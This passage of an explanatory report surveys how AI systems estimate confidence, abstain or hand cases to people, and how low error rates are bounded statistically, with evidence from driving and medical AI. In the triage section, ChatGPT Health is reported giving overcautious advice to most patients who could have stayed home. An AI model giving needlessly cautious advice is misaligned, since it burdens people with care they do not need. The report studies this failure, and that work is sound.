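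TruthRL did best of the trained models. Its reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3 percent of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5 percent for a threshold on the original model's token probabilities. It was 84.6 percent for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

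This suggested training a model only for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards. The table compares the average selective risk of three trained methods with that of the two alternatives at the same coverage. Both alternatives take their confidence from a probe inside the model.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Original model with threshold | Accuracy training, then threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
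| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The combination clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The evidence that it beats TruthRL is weaker, because its lead came entirely from one of the three models. Across all versions of TruthRL, the combination's risk was about 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B but averaged 0.3 points higher on the other two.

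The stronger argument for a threshold is that an operator can adjust it. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. An operator can add a threshold to a model already trained to abstain, but this can only reduce the number of questions the model answers.

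None of these systems came close to an error rate of 0.1 percent on the questions they answered. The lowest rate in the main comparison was 2.1 percent, on an easy set of trivia questions, and that system answered only 46 percent of them. Larger models would probably do better, but the study didn't test them.

Training can also teach a model to decide whether to hand a problem over before attempting it, so that it doesn't write answers nobody will use. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. After training on examples labelled "solve" or "delegate", the models kept on average only 34 percent of their original problem-solving performance in mathematics and 20 percent in science. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the right choice fully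 preserved that performance and usually led to better choices.

A model can delegate the right number of problems and still delegate the wrong ones. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4 percent of the mathematics problems itself, close to the 81.8 percent it could solve, but 21 percent of its decisions about whether to delegate were wrong. With reinforcement learning, 12 percent were wrong.

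That is a high error rate for a decision about when to get help, and the standard for "able to solve" was generous. In mathematics, a model counted as able to solve a problem if it got one right answer in five attempts. Such a model could still fail four times out of five, so its decision to solve a problem itself would not justify leaving it unsupervised.

### What hand-overs cost

Every hand-over policy sends some right answers to a person for checking. In the example with 700 answers and one error, the 300 cases handed over include 49 errors and 251 right answers, so the person checks about six cases for each error caught. With the non-discriminating system, the 300 cases handed over include only 15 errors, so the person checks 20 for each error caught.

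The rule assumes a fixed cost per hand-over, but that cost rises when there are more cases than people can handle. If a team can review 200 cases a day and the system sends 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day. Delaying a payment by a week may cost its owner far more than ten minutes of a reviewer's time. If the cost of a hand-over rises from 10 to 100, the threshold for an error costing 10,000 falls from 99.9 to 99 percent.

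A stricter threshold can increase the number of errors if the extra hand-overs force reviewers to rush. Suppose reviewers correct 95 percent of errors when they have enough time and 70 percent when they rush. With 300 hand-overs, a rushed team would miss about 15 of the 49 errors it received, and the system's own answers would contain one more, for a total of 16. With 200 hand-overs, the system might let 3 errors through, but an unhurried team would miss only about 2 of the other 47, for a total of about 5. These figures are hypothetical, but an operator can measure the real ones by mixing cases with known answers into the queue.

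The burden may also fall unevenly on the people a system serves. Suppose a bank's telephone system handles 800 callers with a common accent and 200 with a rarer one. It transfers 10 percent of the first group to a person and 50 percent of the second, because it is less sure of what they said. The system answers 82 percent of calls overall, and its error rate on those calls could be the same for both groups, but callers with the rarer accent are five times as likely to be sent to a queue.

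Lowering the threshold for the second group would even out the waiting times, but those callers would then get more wrong answers. Better training data for the rarer accent could reduce both problems. If the system is instead overconfident about the rarer accent, it will answer those callers as often as the others but make more mistakes. An operator can find either fault only by measuring coverage and selective risk separately for each group.

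### What people do with the signal

A confidence figure or a hand-over helps only if the person who receives it makes a better decision. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between users and a model. The "calibration gap" is the difference between users' confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well users and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

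The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old models. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained useful information about their errors. The models' usual explanations conveyed little of that information, and participants who read them scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the participants' confidence rose and fell accordingly. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This was a simulation using existing responses, so it doesn't show how people would behave after weeks with a system whose wording always matched its internal confidence.

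Participants got better at judging the model's answers, but this didn't lead them to make better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Their accuracy didn't improve even when the phrases matched the model's confidence. They mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model, so handing the questions over to them would have achieved little.

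People may also stop recognizing the limits of their own knowledge when an AI answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash, which were almost always wrong. The table shows how often people declined when no money was at stake.

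| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: stored wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b, without ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: stored answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

Across the last three experiments, participants without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, and those with it answered 9.2 percent correctly. In experiment 2, average confidence was 30 percent without AI and 76 percent with it. In *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Constantin (2026) puts these figures next to the fall from 44 to 3 percent, but they come from different experiments. In experiment 2, which measured confidence, the fall was from 17 to 1 percent.

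The researchers chose the questions because the model failed them. This let them rule out sensible reliance on a good adviser as an explanation, but the results therefore don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. Someone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust it on a question about a film. No one has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

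Three of the experiments also had versions with money at stake. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. With AI available, they still declined only 2 to 8 percent of the time, though they got more answers right than participants with nothing at stake.

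Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the level of certainty people need before they respond. But participants may simply have applied a sensible threshold to a badly inflated estimate of their chance of being right. In experiment 2, those with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 percent, well above the 50 percent at which answering pays, yet only 17 percent of their responses were right. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

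The paper had not been peer reviewed when Capraro spoke to IBM Think, an IBM publication. According to IBM Think, the study tested no safeguards such as uncertainty labels or competing answers. Still, the results suggest that if a system hands over a case and displays the answer it withheld because its confidence was too low, the reviewer may simply adopt that answer. An operator could hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, and compare error rates with and without this step before relying on it.

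## How a low error rate is guaranteed and checked

A threshold that kept errors below 1 percent on a few hundred past cases may not do so on new ones, because the low error rate may have been due to chance. The remedy is to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors observed, and to accept the threshold only if that higher rate still meets the target.

### Choosing a threshold with an error bound

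Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a procedure that works with any confidence score:

1. Choose a target error rate, a list of candidate thresholds and an acceptable risk that the guarantee will fail, such as 5 percent.
2. Run the finished model on a calibration set of labelled questions, recording its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
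3. For each threshold, count the answers the system would accept and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted answers.
5. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If there is none, the target is unattainable with this model and this data.

The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because the procedure uses them only to rank answers. A score that ranks badly simply leaves fewer answers above the threshold.

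The best bound for step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. With a 5 percent risk, it is the error rate at which the system would have only a 5 percent chance of making as few errors as it did. The table applies this bound to the well-discriminating system from the previous section's risk-coverage curve, treating its 1,000 cases as the calibration set.

| Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, one threshold tried | Upper bound, four thresholds tried |
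|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 900 | 10 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 700 | 1 | 0.14% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Suppose the target error rate is 2 percent. An operator who chose in advance the threshold that accepts 900 answers can keep it, because its bound is 1.9 percent. One who tried all four thresholds has to use the last column and can accept only 700 answers.

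The last column is higher because each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low. If the operator tries four thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 20 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of thresholds, leaving 1.25 percent for each of the four. With 100 thresholds, an error-free group of answers has to be about two and a half times as large as with one threshold to get the same bound. The operator also has to fix the list of thresholds before seeing which answers were right.

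Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The operator starts with a strict threshold, loosens it one step at a time and stops at the first failure. The operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first one that is truly too permissive passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. Dong and Shinnou cite this method to justify leaving out the correction in their experiments. But their printed algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes, rather than stopping at the first failure, so neither their proof nor the usual argument for fixed-sequence testing covers it.

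The experiments tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. On a set of multiple-choice questions, OpenChat-3.5 was wrong 18.2 percent of the time. With a target error rate of 10 percent, it answered 84 percent of the questions with an average error rate of 9.2 percent. With a target of 5 percent, it answered 66 percent and its error rate was 4.3 percent.

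Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, met the 5 percent target on the calibration half in only 14 of the 100 divisions, and in those 14 its error rate on the test half averaged 5.5 percent. The theorem allows this because finding no threshold counts as a success. If 95 of 100 calibration sets produced no threshold, the other five could all produce thresholds that miss the target without breaking the guarantee. An operator who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one produces a threshold therefore has no guarantee.

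Dong and Shinnou also tried the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln 20 / (2n)) to the observed error rate for n accepted answers and a 5 percent risk. It is far too cautious for low error rates. Showing an error rate of at most 0.1 percent would take about 1.5 million error-free answers with the Hoeffding bound and about 3,000 with Clopper–Pearson.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. A simple version with 99 calibration questions works like this:

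1. For each question, record the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 15 percent.
3. For each new question, return every answer to which the model gives at least 15 percent.

If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the probability the model gives its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of ranking in the top 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the sets will then be larger. If the model gives Canberra 63 percent, Melbourne 23 percent and Sydney 14 percent, the set contains Canberra and Melbourne.

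A system can act when the set contains one answer and ask a person otherwise, as some robots do. But the 90 percent guarantee applies to all the sets together, so out of 1,000 questions, about 100 sets may miss the right answer. If 700 sets contain a single answer and all 100 misses are among them, the system will be wrong 14 percent of the time when it acts alone. The threshold procedure above avoids this problem by bounding the error rate among accepted answers.

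### Guarantees for separate groups

Both guarantees apply to an average over all cases, so a group of cases with a high error rate can go unnoticed until it grows. Suppose a system accepts 900 easy questions with a 1 percent error rate and 100 hard ones with a 20 percent error rate. Its overall error rate is 2.9 percent, which meets a target of 3 percent. If hard questions grow to half of those accepted, the overall rate rises to 10.5 percent.

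In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) divided 1,172 science questions into easy, medium and hard thirds and chose one threshold to keep the error rate at or below 10 percent. When they tested it on a mixture in which half the questions were hard, the overall error rate exceeded 10 percent in 47 percent of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 percent for Gemma-3-4B. Choosing a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced these figures to 0, 0 and 11 percent.

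The researchers had defined "hard" by the same confidence score that the threshold used, so that definition alone could have caused the failure. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31 to 39 percent of trials.

Their full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and the narrowest groups at the bottom:

1. Divide the 5 percent risk by the number of groups in the tree.
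2. Starting with the narrowest groups, find the most permissive threshold whose Clopper–Pearson bound meets the target.
3. Set the threshold for each broader group using only the questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, since these tend to be harder.
4. For a new question, try the threshold of its narrowest group first, then those of the broader ones, and abstain if it passes none of them.

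The table compares this method with a single threshold when the mixture of questions stays the same.

| Model | Answered, single threshold | Answered, group method | Error rate, single threshold | Error rate, group method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The group guarantee reduced coverage by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. Some of that loss looks avoidable, because the error rates were near 2 percent, far below the 10 percent allowed. Without the correction for the number of groups, Qwen would have answered 58.4 percent of the questions and still not exceeded the error target in any of 500 trials.

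With the single threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in 9 to 11 percent of trials even when the mixture was unchanged, about twice the permitted 5 percent. Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number, which is a likelier cause than the one they give, a small calibration set of about 586 questions. A Clopper–Pearson bound becomes more cautious with less data, so their explanation is hard to accept. Chance variation in the test half probably also added to the number of trials that exceeded the target.

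### How many error-free trials are enough

If a system's true error rate is p and its trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Time at 50 tasks a day |
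|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | just over a day |
| 1% | 299 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 2 months |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 20 months |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 16 years |

A single household could confirm within a week that an assistant is right 99 percent of the time, but confirming 99.999 percent accuracy would take it more than a decade. For the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, the rule of three would require 3 billion flight hours without such an error.

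These are minimum numbers, and a good system can fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted 0.1 percent, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would need an error rate nearly 60 times lower than the permitted rate. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 4,700 trials if the system makes one error, and about 6,300 if it makes two. The tester has to choose the length in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

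Guaranteeing a low error rate for each group separately takes even more trials. With the Bonferroni correction, showing that the error rate is below 0.1 percent in each of 20 groups takes about 6,000 error-free trials per group, or 120,000 in all.

### Evidence from driving

Driving is the best-documented example of this problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. It used the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

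| What the test has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars, and would need other methods such as simulation and pilot studies.

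Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several US cities, have since driven nearly that far. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
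| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be luck, and confirming it takes far fewer miles than confirming RAND's hypothetical 20 percent improvement. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a significant result. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, which is just short of the 275 million miles RAND said would be needed even with no deaths.

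The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow, so it can't be used to judge how safe the cars are on freeways or in blizzards. The cars can also ask a remote worker for help in unusual situations, so the crash rates don't measure how safe the software would be without human help.

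To study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen, the company also reconstructed real ones from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A simulation can test many rare situations quickly, but the results depend on how realistically it models the other road users.

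### What breaks the guarantee

All of these bounds assume that future cases resemble the tested ones, so a distribution shift can break a guarantee even when the calculation is correct. The change in the share of hard questions was one example, and rewording the prompt can be worse. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B under its usual prompt, where the error rate was 7.3 percent. When they asked the model to reason step by step and kept the old threshold, the error rate rose to 20.3 percent, twice the target. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7 percent, but the model then answered 36 percent of the questions instead of 67 percent.

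A shift can also make a system too cautious to be useful. With thresholds chosen on a harder set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 29 percent of the science questions, and the other two models answered none. With a new threshold set on 500 labelled science questions, Llama answered 70 percent. Twenty-five labelled questions were too few, because even 25 answers without an error leave an upper bound of 11 percent on the error rate.

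Dependent cases make a test look larger than it is. Suppose an office tests an invoice program on 3,000 invoices, 100 from each of 30 suppliers, and finds no errors. If the program gets either all or none of a supplier's invoices right, the office has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. In practice the dependence is usually weaker. A common approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per supplier and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same supplier's invoices. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 invoices count as about 275 independent ones, and the bound is 1.1 percent.

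Updating the model restarts the count, since Dong and Shinnou's guarantee requires the model and its settings to stay fixed. An assistant that does 50 tasks a day and gets a new model every month completes about 1,500 tasks per version. Even if it made no errors, that would be too few tasks to show that a version's error rate is below 0.2 percent. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but it can't rule out a fault in the latest release. The company also assesses each release separately before using it.

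An operator can watch for these problems by checking a random sample of accepted answers. If the error rate jumps from 0.1 to 5 percent, checking 50 answers a day has a 92 percent chance of finding an error on the first day. But if the rate rises to only 0.5 percent, those checks would find an average of one error every four days, so the operator could need weeks to distinguish the rise from bad luck.

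### Tests with faulty questions

Errors in a test limit how low an error rate it can be used to confirm. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples from fifteen popular tests that many researchers considered solved. They gave each question to several models and inspected those where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. Their count of faults is a minimum, because they didn't inspect questions on which all the models agreed with the key.

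On most of the tests, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which leading models scored about 95 percent, the researchers removed 26 of the 300 questions they sampled. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of faulty questions in GSM8K at 5 percent.)

If 26 of a test's 300 questions are faulty, its scores can't reliably distinguish 95 percent accuracy from 99 percent. A model that gets 99 percent of the sound questions right could score from 90 to 99 percent, depending on how many of its answers to the faulty questions match the answer key. A model that gets 95 percent of them right could score from 87 to 95 percent, so a score of 93 percent could come from either model.

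The models also made real mistakes that researchers had dismissed as noise. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed to identify "it" as the coffee. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well answer correctly, but the problem with the tests doesn't depend on the model.

Even after cleaning, a test set needs enough questions to show a low error rate. Showing an error rate below 1 percent takes 299 correct answers in a row, and none of the fifteen cleaned sets has more than 274 questions. Even a perfect score on one of them wouldn't show that a model is 99 percent reliable on that kind of question.

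Faulty labels in a calibration set usually make a system look less accurate than it is, which tends to make it too cautious. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 5 percent of the calibration labels, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85 to 57 percent. Reversing 10 percent reduced it to 8.5 percent.

A lenient grader is more dangerous, because it makes the guarantee false. On open questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if software scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. "Parliament met in Canberra" and "Parliament met in Melbourne" could well count as the same answer under this rule. The guarantee would then limit how often answers fail the similarity check, but the share of wrong answers could be much higher.

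## Confidence and abstention in the clinic

Medical AI systems handle uncertainty in different ways. A chatbot answers almost anything a patient types. A mammography program scores each image so that two radiologists can read the riskiest ones. A hospital alarm sounds when a patient's estimated risk exceeds a threshold. A service in Utah prepares routine prescription renewals but refers some requests to a doctor. Doctors and nurses also make mistakes in this work, so the fair standard for each system is their error rate, where anyone has measured it.

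### Confidence on medical questions

Larger language models tend to be better calibrated on medical questions than smaller ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,487 US medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset. The calibration error was below 10 percent for GPT-4o, over 30 percent for GPT-3.5 and over 40 percent for the small open model Phi-3-Mini. Token probability gave better Brier scores than stated confidence, though GPT-4o's improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. A score of 0.10 is modest, because a model that was right 89 percent of the time would get it by reporting 89 percent confidence for every answer.

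Stated confidence was nearly useless for choosing which answers to withhold on the Chinese nurse licensing exam. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* tested four systems on 237 questions and counted a confidence rating of 8 or more as high. The table shows what would happen, based on those counts, if an operator accepted only the high-confidence answers.

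| Model | Error rate, all answers | Coverage at a rating of 8 or more | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 36.3% | 93.7% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 97.9% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.8% | 97.9% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 13.5% | 98.7% | 12.8% |

For three of the four systems, high ratings were significantly more common among right answers than among wrong ones. But the difference was too small to help, since 88 to 94 percent of each system's wrong answers also had a high rating. A cut-off at 9 or 10 might work better.

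The results were no better when models explained radiology findings to patients. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the strongest correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.124, so confidence accounted for at most about 1.5 percent of the variation in accuracy. The models presented 88.4 percent of their worst errors with high confidence. The figure was 61.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100 percent for Grok.

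Agreement among repeated answers has also been an unreliable sign of accuracy on some clinical problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used it to measure the confidence of models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on problems where a familiar pattern of reasoning leads to the wrong answer. The models were overconfident despite low accuracy, especially the smaller ones, probably because a model that follows the familiar pattern makes the same mistake each time, as in the Canberra example.

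These studies tested models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Exam questions are also easier than patients' questions in that they include all the information needed to answer them. Patients often leave out something important, and the best reply may then be to ask about it.

### Chatbots and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

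Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. Three physicians chose the correct level of urgency for each of the 60 vignettes, or two neighbouring levels where either was reasonable. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether something such as poor insurance made care hard to get. This gave 16 variants of each vignette and a total of 960 answers. The table covers the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level.

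| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, or 52 percent, and each time advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was too cautious with 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. Comments from friends or relatives mattered mostly in the borderline cases, where they increased the rate of changed answers from 3.3 to 13.3 percent.

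The 52 percent covers only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other five all came from the 16 ketoacidosis answers for which ChatGPT Health had lab results, perhaps because mildly abnormal results made the case look less urgent. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of 17 percent, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the system struggled in more complicated cases where time mattered.

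OpenAI objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The researchers had told the system to pick one of four letters and not to ask questions, which isn't how people normally use a chatbot.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same vignettes, but only the basic variant of each. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words without changing the facts, and let the models answer either with a letter or in prose. Two language models then assigned a letter to each prose answer.

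| Wording | Answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 50% |

Prose answers did worse mainly because a single letter can't represent them. For the ketoacidosis case with symptoms only, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a miss. All the misses in the last row were of this kind.

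Conditional advice is a form of abstention, because the model postpones part of the decision until the patient supplies a missing fact. About 60 percent of the prose answers to the rewritten vignettes contained such a condition, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. A test with only one message can't show what the patient does next. She may well get the right advice a minute later if she checks her glucose, but she could die if she goes to bed instead.

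So 52 percent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in actual use. But the replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health recognizes emergencies reliably, because it tested other models. Those models also did badly in every format on the asthma case with symptoms only, with at most a third of their answers recommending the emergency department. The physician who audited the replication doubted that this case was an emergency.

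Another finding is harder to explain by the choice of letters. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal lab results. A patient could therefore lose the banner by adding test results that don't make suicide any less likely.

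Neither study measured how often doctors or nurses would miss the same emergencies, and doctors don't always agree on the right answer. When the auditing physician reviewed 15 disputed answers in the replication, the physician's own choice fell within the official range only six times. These cases were unusually difficult, so the result isn't an error rate, but it means a perfect score on this test would partly reflect agreement with three particular doctors.

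Earlier AI triage tools have lower published rates of under-triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools' advice was not urgent enough in 2 to 17 percent of cases. No study in the review reported serious harm caused by the AI. These figures can't be compared directly with the 52 percent, because the lowest rate may come from a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors, and most primary care patients don't have emergencies.

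### Choosing which mammograms need two readers

Screening programmes in Sweden and several other European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

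*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this method or to two readers without AI. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
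| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI method cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers. Cutting two readings per image by 44 percent leaves an average of about 1.1, so two radiologists must have read only about a tenth of the images.

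The trial doesn't establish that AI leads to "fewer missed cancer cases", as the university's headline claims. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was not much worse, meaning an increase in interval cancers of less than 20 percent. It narrowly met that aim, as the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

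The gain in sensitivity is better established, though its value to patients is less clear. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, as calculated from the published figures. That is 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, when treatment could still have worked, and some might never have caused harm.

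Two trained radiologists read every image and missed about 26 percent of the cancers that were found within two years. A rule requiring every screening method to have at least 99 percent sensitivity would shut down the existing service.

MASAI doesn't show that the program could clear images without a radiologist, since at least one radiologist read every image. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in past screening images, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found. If the program had cleared every image with a lower score, it would have missed the other 12.9 percent. At that rate, it would miss about 34 of the 262 cancers found without AI in MASAI.

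A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of these cancers, which would halve the number missed. But both versions gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. The update made the program better at recognizing cancers that radiologists already find but not those they miss, some of which may not have been visible in the images.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Software that reports chest X-rays on its own would clear an image only if its estimated chance of an abnormality was below a strict threshold. It would abstain on every other image and leave it to a radiologist. If 400 of 1,000 X-rays are normal, the software can save at most 40 percent of the reading, however accurate it is, because the other 600 still need a radiologist's report.

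*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to look for mistakes in 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 important missed findings, mostly lung nodules, a miss rate of about one in 700 X-rays. The true rate is probably higher, because the study could count only the misses the software detected.

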